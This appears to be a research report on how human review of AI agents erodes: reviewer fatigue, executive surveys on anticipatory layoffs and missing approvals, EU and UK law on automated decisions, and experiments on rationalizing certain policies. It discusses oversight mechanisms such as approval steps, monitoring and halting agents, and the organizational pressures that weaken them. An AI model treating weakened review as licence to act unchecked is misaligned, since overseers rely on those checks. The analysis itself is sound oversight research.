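An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The person using it has to pursue a goal while also judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. Repeated requests for approval tire people, and they start to take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

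Over time, overseers lose track of what the system is doing. They also lose skill, as reviewers do when they see only a small sample of cases. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for emergencies.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't measure it in a working agent. Developers often use human approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training can favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next reviewer less careful, so approvals become even less informative.

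The evidence is stronger for fatigue within a session than for a loss of skill over months. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. For the longer-term effect, the paper relies mostly on developers' own accounts and on studies of other uses of AI, such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It includes no study that follows the same overseers of agents for a year and tests them on errors along the way. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is also some evidence against a general decline, at least for programmers.

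Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while a plan is under way. They also consider the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete, and reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. The second reply is convincing for decisions that depend on what an organization wants, but less so for a narrow task such as spotting a destructive command, where an automated check has already done much better than people.

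Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that would change both the software and the job. Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the agent's, or examine a finished batch of related actions instead of approving each one. Managers could rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, plant known errors, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They could also drop output targets for reviewers and make sure nobody reviews work they benefit from approving. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data against them. The remedies also cost money that the insurer's business case has already counted as savings.

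### Whether erosion needs a narrative

Review can erode without any claim that automation is inevitable. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had no budget to meet and no colleagues to replace, yet they caught fewer dangerous commands later in the session. Reviewing a few dozen routine requests is enough to explain the decline. Anything they had heard about the future of AI came before the session began, so it can't easily explain the change.

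The narrative could still influence what an organization does when it discovers the problem. Suppose an audit shows that the insurer's two remaining examiners catch one wrong payment in 20. The insurer could give them fewer claims and more time, use an automated check instead, or change nothing. An executive who is convinced that human review is disappearing has little reason to pay for the first option. This is a hypothesis, since none of these field studies followed an organization as it made such a choice.

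Executives can also mistake the result of an earlier staffing cut for proof that people are bad at checking. The two examiners catch little partly because the cut left them too little time for each claim. If the insurer uses their results to justify removing the approval step, its decision will rest on the effects of the budget cut that removed their six colleagues. It should instead compare the agent with examiners who have time to do the job.

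### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or stop the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that organizations using such systems must give overseers enough training, authority and support. Two people must verify a match from a biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. For most other systems, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so monitoring with the power to stop the system may be enough.

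These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

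The content of the duties has changed less than the dates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gained time. A company buying a hiring system now could therefore include Article 14's requirements in the contract, which would be cheaper than adding an override after the reviewers have left.

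Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that a system makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) describes this as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

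In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a separate package, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could make the decision instead. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this change. The existing article applies unless the EU adopts a different text.

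The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organizations to fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. In most cases, this replaces a general restriction on automated decisions with a right of appeal. An organization can avoid these duties by showing meaningful human involvement, which gives it a reason to keep some review but also to exaggerate how much its reviewers do.

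The hypothetical insurer could probably comply with all three laws without keeping its approval step. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling water-damage claims. Refusing a large claim may well count as a significant decision under Article 22. The insurer could argue that automation is necessary for the contract. A regulator might disagree, but if the argument succeeded, the insurer would owe the customer a human decision only on request. In the UK it would not need that argument unless it used sensitive data. If the insurer wants an examiner to release each payment, it will have to put that in its own specification.

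## Surveys of executives

Purchase records and usage logs each describe one organization or product, while surveys can reach hundreds of organizations. In 2025 and 2026, consultancies, researchers and news sites repeatedly asked executives whether they had cut jobs because of AI and how they supervised it. The answers help test two parts of the claim that a forecast leads organizations to remove reviewers. If the claim is true, organizations should be cutting staff before they have results and letting systems run without a person checking them.

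### Cutting jobs before the results arrive

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, reported on a survey of 1,006 senior executives conducted the month before. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes the main results. In anticipation of AI, 39 percent of executives said their organizations had made low to moderate cuts in headcount, 21 percent said they had made large cuts, and another 29 percent said they were hiring fewer people. Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*, reported that only 2 percent had made large cuts tied to AI they had put into use.

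This finding is the surveys' most direct evidence that expectations change staffing. The hypothetical insurer would belong to the 60 percent, because six examiners left when it budgeted for a saving that the agent had not yet delivered.

The Return on AI Institute's press release *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* exaggerates the gap. It divides 60 percent by 2 percent to get thirty, but the 60 percent includes small cuts while the 2 percent covers only large ones. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten. Some companies in the 60 percent may not have cut anyone yet, since the report refers to "actual or planned" reductions, according to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

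Ten to one is still a large difference, but executives who cut staff early may have had evidence for doing so. In the same survey, 45 percent said they got a great deal of value from AI, and another 45 percent said they got a moderate amount. An insurer whose AI agent did well in a three-month trial might reasonably expect to need fewer people next year. If it cut staff now, its head of claims would truthfully tick "in anticipation" on the survey.

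*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), compares expected declines in employment with reported ones. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's total employment over the next year. In 2026, about half that share, or roughly 16 percent, reported an actual decline, while the share expecting one in the coming year rose to 39 percent.

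The higher forecast in McKinsey's later survey could reflect a belief in inevitability that persisted after earlier forecasts failed, but it could also be reasonable given how much AI improved between the surveys. McKinsey also doesn't say that the same people answered in both years. The share of respondents who attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI stayed at about 37 percent, although 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. Many executives may have seen AI help with their own work and assumed that it would also save their company money.

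McKinsey's 16 percent and Davenport and Srinivasan's 60 percent are hard to reconcile. Part of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted. A company that dismissed 50 customer service agents and hired 60 engineers has cut jobs in anticipation of AI, but its total employment has grown. Davenport and Srinivasan also surveyed only top executives, who may know of cuts that other respondents don't, or may like to describe ordinary cuts as preparation for AI. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of companies that have replaced people because of a forecast.

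Intelligibberish's *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (2026) reports on a March 2026 Duke University survey of 750 finance chiefs, in which 44 percent of companies planned AI-related job cuts that year. The planned cuts totaled about 502,000 jobs, well under 1 percent of US employment, so most of these companies must have planned small cuts. The survey's director, John Graham, called the productivity that executives were seeing "more of a wish than a realized fact". The "9x" in the title compares this estimate with 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025. That number is close to Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count of publicly announced layoffs, which would miss many small cuts that companies never announce.

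In IBM's 2025 study of chief executives, many acknowledged investing in some technologies before they understood their value, because they feared falling behind. This supports the second link in the causal chain, that beliefs affect budgets, but the executives' belief was about competitors, not the inevitability of automation.

#### Cuts and returns

*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Gartner found that about 80 percent of organizations piloting or deploying "autonomous business" technology had reduced their workforce, by their own report, and that the rate was nearly the same at organizations with high returns as at those with modest or negative ones. If organizations cut staff because their systems had become good enough, those with the best systems should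 have cut more often.

The result counts against the "good enough" explanation for job cuts in general. It doesn't show that the cuts failed, because a company might have had even lower returns if it had kept everyone. The 80 percent figure also doesn't measure the effect of AI. Angelo writes that many companies had reduced their workforce whether or not they had adopted AI, and Gartner gives no comparison figure for similar companies that had not tried the technology. If 75 percent of those companies had also cut jobs in the same period, AI would explain little of the 80 percent.

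Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst behind the study, thinks the cuts at many companies were small and "a kind of one-time exercise". Gartner's headline suggests a motive, that layoffs "may create budget room". This fits Ma's finding, based on company announcements, that some companies cut staff to free up money before investing in AI. Such a company could make cuts without having seen good results from AI or believing that automation is inevitable.

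Some employers also cut too many jobs. HCAMag cites research by the outplacement firm Careerminds in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25 to 50 percent of the roles they had cut, and 35.6 percent had rehired for more than half. Some employers said their AI tools needed more human insight than they expected. The need for human review could explain some of the rehiring, but the figures cover all kinds of roles.

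Executives' explanations of job cuts are also unreliable. People Managing People describes a December 2025 Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, in which 59 percent admitted they emphasized AI when announcing layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. Managers have less reason to mislead in an anonymous survey than when speaking to investors, but someone who has spent months explaining a cut as preparation for AI may repeat that explanation out of habit or have come to believe it. This would inflate the count of anticipatory cuts in every survey that relies on executives' stated reasons.

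### Speed and missing approvals

Job cuts are only indirect evidence of what happened to human review. In February 2026, EY asked about oversight more directly in a poll of 500 business leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 85 percent said their organization put speed to market first, and that 52 percent of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight.

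The full wording makes the 85 percent less alarming. The shares for the two answers add up to 100 percent, so executives apparently had to choose between two descriptions:

- Their organization prioritizes "speed-to-market and iterative innovation" and manages regulatory and ethical risks as the technology develops in real use.
- Their organization prioritizes "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment".

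Each description combines several things, and the second is extreme because few companies vet any product exhaustively. An insurer that tested its agent for a month, launched it for small claims and had an examiner release every payment would probably choose the first. The question measures attitudes to launching products, and a company can launch a product quickly while still having people review what it does.

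The 52 percent is executives' estimate of a share of projects, not companies, and it concerns approval of the projects, not of their outputs. A claims team that starts using a chatbot to draft letters without asking anyone is running an unapproved project, even if an adjuster reads and corrects every letter. Conversely, the insurer's board formally approved the agent that now pays claims with hardly any checking. Executives' answers about who can stop a project are more relevant to oversight. Half said their governance or ethics leaders could halt an important project on their own authority if it failed safety or ethical standards, and 42 percent said that halting one required the board or chief executive. This difference in authority may matter more than the preference for speed, because the authority to refuse a purchase mattered a great deal in the interviews with city employees about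 procurement.

EY reported that 97 percent of executives regarded the pursuit of autonomous AI as a high or essential priority. It defined autonomous AI as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level, a much more ambitious goal than an agent that pays insurance claims for water damage. Executives who want such systems eventually may have no plans to remove any particular human review.

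#### EY's September poll

The poll that EY (2026) published in September is more useful because it asked what companies had done. It covered 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98 percent had a formal policy for governing AI, but 47 percent acknowledged that someone had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports the same 47 percent. Another 26 percent couldn't detect unauthorized agents in their own systems.

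These figures look like decoupling. The respondents also identified a cause by connecting the bypassing with deadlines. A deadline might come from an executive who thinks automation is inevitable, or from a customer contract or a quarterly savings target. A single bypass puts a company in the 47 percent, so the figure doesn't measure how often companies ignore their own rules.

EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 91 percent of the companies polled used AI agents, and 85 percent of those said that some systems worked without real-time human involvement. That is about 77 percent of all the companies polled. But "some systems" could mean one agent that sorts incoming email, and a company that reviews an agent's work the next morning could give the same answer.

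Among companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92 percent found problems, and Neely writes that these reviews changed decisions about deployment. This suggests that review is worth having, but EY's assurance business sells this kind of work, so it would help to know how serious the problems were.

#### More monitoring and less approval

EconoTimes also reports on a larger survey, in which EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Agents could make or approve important business decisions at 41 percent of their organizations, start financial transactions at 21 percent, and sign contracts at 19 percent. At 65 percent, someone could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, so about a third lacked even this safeguard, which Nadella recommends.

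EY singled out the 6 percent of organizations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Of these organizations, 54 percent were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. Among organizations that had seen an agent do something wrong, 77 percent of the first group said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62 percent of the rest.

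Executives in this group gave up approval before action because they thought they had replaced it with something better, or at least cheaper. That supports the "good enough" explanation for the removal of some checks, although "good enough" here describes the controls around the agent and not necessarily the agent itself. The group has only about 105 organizations, and fewer had seen a wrong action. An organization that detects problems well should also find more of them, which makes the 77 percent more impressive. But EY relied on organizations to report their own success, and they could not report wrong payments they had failed to notice.

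#### The same companies on speed and control

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that for each of five categories of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could either act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents, at 59 percent.

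The figure was 56 percent for robotic process automation, which usually means software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying figures from one form to another. Companies have run such software for years so that nobody has to approve each step. The survey therefore can't show how much of this autonomy is new, or whether a person ever reviewed the work.

A better sign of decay is that 45 percent of managers believed their employees used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. Checking is presumably part of these employees' jobs, so their review has become nominal even though no one removed it. However, the managers were guessing about what their employees did. In addition, 37 percent said that AI had created confusion about who owns a decision, which makes it hard for a manager to know who checks it.

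In Vanson Bourne's survey, 45 percent of respondents placed strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, and only 26 percent named deploying AI as quickly as possible. The technology executives EY surveyed seemed to prefer speed by 85 to 15. The two surveys covered different industries, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. Respondents avoided the extreme answer in both surveys, since deploying "as quickly as possible" sounds reckless and the "exhaustive" vetting in EY's question sounds wasteful.

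Vanson Bourne also found that 87 percent thought AI projects needed faster authorization to stay competitive. Of these, 91 percent wanted approval and monitoring to become more effective. Pogorelec infers that people who want a shorter sign-off don't trust it, but they might also want one good reviewer instead of several slow committees. The 87 percent figure is better evidence of competitive pressure than of a belief that automation is inevitable, though the question suggested that reason to respondents by mentioning competitiveness.

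In December, EY (2026) announced that top executives put trust and control of data ahead of deployment speed and would accept slower rollouts to get them, a very different headline from March's. The finding comes from a series of surveys across many industries, which reached 534 senior leaders in the spring (EY, 2026). It may show that other industries are more cautious than technology companies, but it can't show that the technology companies changed their minds.

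### Signs that companies are keeping review

Surveys by KPMG, another accounting and consulting firm, appear to show companies keeping human checks as they deploy more agents. Every quarter, KPMG surveys leaders of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The 2025 results come from CIO Dive, and the first-quarter 2026 results come from KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026).

| Quarter | What leaders reported | Share |
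|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | They put people in the loop because they lack trust in agents | 45% |
| Third, 2025 | The same | More than 60% |
| First, 2026 | A person validates outputs but does not oversee each action or decision | 57% |
| First, 2026 | They have identified high-risk uses in which agents may not decide alone | 43% |
| Third, 2026 | They have defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not decide alone | 49% |

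The clearest increase came between the second and third quarters of 2025. Only 130 leaders took part in the third-quarter survey, so even with a random sample its figure could easily be off by eight points in either direction. The increase of at least 15 points is still probably too large to be chance alone.

The wording had changed by 2026, so that year's 57 percent may not be a slight retreat. The new answer excludes companies with stricter oversight, where a person approves each of an agent's actions. KPMG also asked how leaders would manage the risk of agents over the next 6 to 12 months, but wrote in its summary that most organizations "now require human validation", which is stronger than the answers justify. Leaders could choose the same answer whether employees examined every output or a few each week.

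The figures for high-risk uses are easier to compare. KPMG reports that 49 percent of companies prohibited some of these uses by the third quarter of 2026, six points more than in the first. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) gives a sample of 204 for the second quarter. With samples of about that size, a difference of up to ten points could arise by chance, so this is weak evidence of an increase. It is somewhat better evidence that nearly half of large companies say they prohibit some high-risk uses. What they prohibit matters more, because an insurer that forbids its agent to settle claims above $1 million would count toward the 49 percent even if it had only two such claims a year.

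In the second-quarter release, 61 percent of organizations also had "approval processes". This figure appears among others on the cost of running AI, next to limits on usage, and doesn't measure human review of AI decisions. By the third quarter, 74 percent required a cost review before approving a project, so companies had apparently become stricter about AI spending, though not necessarily about reviewing AI decisions.

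#### A sharp change in one month

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), published by the technology news site VentureBeat, reported a much larger shift. In July 2026, 75 percent of respondents whose organizations used autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone or were working to allow this within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56 percent, while the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20 to 42 percent.

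The 56 percent consists of 32 percent that already allowed changes without human review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24 percent that were building toward it. Companies in the second group could easily abandon their plans, and so leave the 56 percent, without restoring any human review. The August survey had 140 respondents, but 16 percent of them worked for organizations without autonomous agents, so the main figures are based on about 118 people.

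VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its readers and panel members in July and August, and respondents chose whether to take part. In August, 53 percent of respondents made the final decision on buying AI, compared with 44 percent in July. Plumb checked whether this difference explained the drop and found that the share fell further among final decision-makers alone, from 88 to 61 percent. She concludes that the shift was meaningful within the surveyed organizations.

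That is less certain because the share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month. Large organizations rarely adopt software that quickly, so it seems more likely that the August sample contained more of OpenAI's customers. If the two groups differed that much in the tools they used, they may have differed as much in their attitude to human approval, whatever their role in purchasing.

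Spending plans also showed no matching change. In August, 30 percent of respondents chose human review as the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, compared with 31 percent in July. If many companies had just decided to keep people in charge of approvals, more of them would probably have planned to increase spending on human review.

Of the August respondents whose organizations test agents before launch, 61 percent reported at least one case in the past year in which an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. Such failures are a good argument for human approval, but the survey cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind. Amodei's essay on slowing AI development cannot have caused the drop, because it was published in September, after the survey.

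Executives disagree about how much autonomous AI will decide without people. Angelo cites a separate Gartner survey in which about a third of chief executives and other leaders expected it to help people make decisions but not make them on its own, while 27 percent expected it to decide with little or no human involvement. If nearly all executives believed that AI would inevitably replace human decisions, the second share should be much larger.

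### Sponsors, samples and stated policies

Most of these surveys come from firms with something to sell. EY advertises its service *Know Your AI* (2023) by saying that accountability starts with "evidence, controls and human oversight", and a finding that adoption is outpacing oversight helps to sell it. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports on a survey by Grant Thornton, an accounting firm that also has an advisory business. The survey found that 78 percent of nearly 1,000 leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of AI governance within 90 days. That figure includes leaders who were fairly confident.

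Organizations can also benefit commercially from survey findings that point to problems with how companies adopt AI. OneTrust sells privacy and governance software, and 96 percent of respondents to its survey said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). A supplier that offers faster reviews benefits when customers find their current ones slow. The Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm founded by Davenport and Srinivasan, helps companies measure the value of AI, so it benefits from a finding that companies cut jobs without measuring that value.

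Survey sponsors can get a convenient result without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and the headline and can leave dull answers out of the press release. News sites usually repeat the headline and rarely print the questionnaire. The most trustworthy figures are therefore those the sponsor would have preferred not to find. For example, McKinsey, which sells AI projects, reported that the share of companies where AI had any effect on profits had not grown in a year.

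Executives who agree to answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than other executives, and perhaps further along in using it. EY gives a margin of error of four percentage points for its February poll, but that covers only random variation in sampling, not this bias. A larger sample doesn't correct the bias either, so Vanson Bourne's 3,600 respondents could share it.

Executives may also not know whether anyone really reviews an agent's work, as the UK's data protection regulator found with most of the employers it dealt with. In a 2026 IBM study of 1,000 top executives, seven in ten reported unclear decision rights. A chief executive may report that people validate outputs, unaware that two overworked examiners stopped following that policy months ago, or report that agents run alone when an adjuster still checks the photographs.

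An auditor who visited 50 companies and timed the reviewers could learn more about human review than another survey of 500 executives. Failing that, a survey could ask for numbers that a department has to look up, such as how many of the agent's decisions people examined last month, how many they changed, and how many hours they spent on review. Many respondents would leave these questions blank, which would also be evidence about the state of review.

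### Measuring belief in inevitability

No published question in these surveys distinguishes a belief that automation is inevitable from an ordinary forecast. The closest comes from the consultancy Mercer, which surveyed nearly 12,000 executives, human resources leaders, investors and employees. According to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, 99 percent of the chief executives expected AI and automation to cause at least some reduction in headcount within two years. A chief executive who had already decided to eliminate ten jobs would agree, even without believing that the decision was forced.

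Fear of losing their jobs may also lead executives to sound more convinced about AI than they are. Allwork.Space describes a survey in which 61 percent of executives thought they could lose their job if they failed to lead their organization through the transition to AI. These executives have good reason to repeat that AI is coming and to buy it quickly, even if they have private doubts.

A better measure would have to find out whether executives think that a decision to keep a check would make any difference. A survey could ask each executive to pick one kind of decision that a person now checks before it takes effect, and then to answer three questions with a probability:

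1. How likely is it that your organization will have stopped this check three years from now?
2. Suppose your board resolved this year to keep it. How likely is it then?
3. Suppose your board resolved to keep it, and none of your competitors stopped theirs. How likely is it then?

Three executives who give the same forecast could hold quite different beliefs.

| Executive | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Belief |
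|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | The check will probably go, but the board can keep it |
| B | 80% | 75% | 15% | Competitors will force the board to give it up |
| C | 80% | 75% | 70% | The check will go whatever anyone decides |

Only C believes the inevitability narrative. A survey that includes only the first question, as Mercer's in effect did, would count all three as believers. C might have a specific reason for believing it, such as a software supplier that is about to remove the approval screen, so the survey should also include a question about why respondents believe it.

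To link the belief to removal, the researchers would return a year later and ask the department that runs the check, not the executive, whether the check still exists and how many decisions it changed. At the start, they would need to record the savings target, the agent's error rate and the number of close competitors. If 10 percent of companies led by people like A dropped the check within the year, and 20 percent of those led by people like C did, about 200 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The total of about 400 is smaller than that of EY's February poll, but the researchers would have to screen many more executives if few think like C.

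Even this survey would leave it unclear whether the belief in inevitability led to the decision to dismiss the examiners. An executive who has already made that decision privately may come to believe that nobody could have kept them, because the thought is comforting. The record of savings targets would help to detect this, but only where someone had written the target down before the survey began.

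## Experiments on how people respond to what seems certain

Unlike a survey, an experiment can show whether a belief came before a decision, because researchers randomly choose who is told that something is certain and then compare what the groups do. Psychologists have done this with new laws, and social scientists have since done something similar with forecasts about AI.

Psychology long had two conflicting accounts of how people respond when someone restricts their freedom. In rationalization, people find merits in the restriction and decide they never much wanted what they are losing. In reactance, they resent the restriction and want the freedom more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggested that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain. Most research on rationalization had concerned things that had already happened or definitely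 would, while research on reactance had left people a way around the restriction. In a 1966 study, for example, people rated a record as more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift, but they could still have bought it in a shop.

### Speed limits and cell phones

In the first of two studies, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

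Students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more than the control group did. Those who thought it was only likely tended to like them less than the control group did, though this difference just missed statistical significance. Only students who drove often showed these effects.

Each group had only about 25 students, so the study could reliably detect only large effects. The second, larger study asked 258 US residents about a ban on using a cell phone while driving. Two versions presented the ban as uncertain, one with a quite small chance that officials would vote against it and the other with a reasonable chance. Participants rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much it would bother them if they couldn't.

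Laurin and colleagues also wanted to rule out the possibility that people who hear a law will definitely pass might simply infer that nobody objects to it and that it must be a good law. They had half the participants read about a ban in India, which gave the same grounds for that inference but would not restrict them. When the ban was certain to pass, participants who read about one in the United States cared less about using a phone while driving than those who read about one in India, but when it was only likely to pass, those who expected it at home cared more.

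The results are weaker when the comparison group is Americans who read about no ban. The paper reports three degrees of freedom for these two-group comparisons, which would usually have one. If the correct number is one, neither the certain ban nor the very likely ban had a statistically significant effect, although the comparisons with India still hold.

### Why "very likely" differs from "certain"

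People who read that the ban was very likely had about the same attitudes as those who read that it was only somewhat likely, not those who read that it was certain. Laurin and colleagues think people are motivated both to protect their freedoms and to adapt to what they can't change. Objecting to a restriction can be useful while it might still fail, but only makes it harder to live with once it is certain. This pattern fits a theory that Schumpe and Leander (2025) describe in *Rebels for a Reason*, in which people put the least effort into resisting when resistance is either very easy or impossible.

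If the same happens in companies, the vendor's forecast that automatic payment will probably come might lead the insurer's employees to defend the examiners' check, while a claim that it will certainly come might lead them to decide the check was never worth much. That would be one psychological route to discursive closure, because employees would talk themselves out of their objections and nobody would have to suppress them. But a manager who discounts a vendor's "certainly" as sales talk may take it to mean "probably" and resist.

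The result for students who seldom drove limits how much rationalization can explain. A board member who has never examined a claim is like those students, with little to lose if human review is removed. The examiners have the most to lose. Rationalization may therefore explain why examiners accept the change better than it explains why a board makes it. The head of claims is in between, because the department would lose some control over its payments.

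People may also respond differently to companies' rules than to laws. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) studied restrictions imposed by organizations and other systems that people belong to. Participants responded favorably to a restriction when nobody drew their attention to it, or when someone did but they had little mental capacity to spare. A vendor might therefore meet less resistance by not mentioning the approval step than by announcing that its removal is inevitable.

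### Opposition before and after a rule takes effect

Much larger studies have since examined how opposition changes once a rule takes effect. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, used survey data from 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 participants. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat belt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), the experiments asked people in Britain and Germany about measures such as a vaccine mandate and a tax on meat. Half were told the measure was about to start, and half that it had been in place for a year.

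People objected more to planned rules than to existing ones in both the surveys and the experiments. Before a rule started, they thought more about what they personally would lose, and afterward more about what society gained. Telling them about the benefits to society in advance reduced their opposition. People may also object less when they hear that a rule has been in place for a year because they can infer that it caused no disaster.

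Kristin Laurin found a similar change in field studies described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. San Francisco residents surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect liked it more than those surveyed a week earlier. In Ontario, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would soon ban it. After the law took effect, they said the share had been smaller than they first reported. Once the approval step was gone, the insurer's managers might likewise remember that the examiners had never caught much.

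These results don't fully agree with the 2012 experiments, in which certainty was enough to change attitudes before any law took effect. Perhaps people oppose a rule less once it is certain, and less still once they have lived under it. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm compared planned rules with existing ones rather than certain rules with likely ones, and some participants may have thought a planned rule could still be stopped. Either way, a lack of complaints a year after a company drops human review is poor evidence that the review was useless.

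The psychological explanation for the change in attitudes is also less certain than the change itself. The idea of rationalization draws partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people try to reduce conflicts between their thoughts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes an attempt by many laboratories to repeat a 1983 dissonance experiment, and the results cast doubt on the established account.

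### Forecasts of job-threatening AI

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave US adults forecasts that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that, among the 2,440 participants, earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. Compared with the control group, the three forecasts taken together raised concern about unemployment but didn't change views on policy.

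According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased participants' worry about losing their own jobs, perhaps because they found it more believable. A forecast for 2026 may have seemed far-fetched in early 2024, but AI has advanced so much since then that people might respond differently now.

Support for limiting automation did not fall in response to the forecasts, which is mild evidence against the idea that such forecasts end debate by making resistance seem pointless. But the experiment varied when the technology was predicted to arrive, not whether anyone could influence the outcome. Participants could believe that it would arrive in 2030 and still think that Congress or their employer would decide how to use it.

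Other research suggests that beliefs about automation can affect what people want. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh report that US workers' perceived risk of losing their jobs to automation has a causal effect on their policy preferences and their plans at work. The forecasts in the 2024 experiment may have been too weak to change people's existing beliefs.

#### Two-minute videos for managers

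Managers can act on what they hear more directly than the general public can. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee. In November 2025, each participant watched one of three videos, which were about two minutes long.

- The control video gave general facts about AI companies and their products.
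- The productivity video summarized research on how AI tools help people get more done.
- The labor video summarized evidence on which jobs AI could take over and its early effects on employment.

The labor video made managers much less willing to adopt AI or argue for it at work. The effect was 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which put about two thirds of those who watched it below the control group's average. The video led them to see fewer benefits and more risks in AI, and these changes in belief accounted for most of the effect. The productivity video made no difference on average, probably because most managers were already optimistic, but it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

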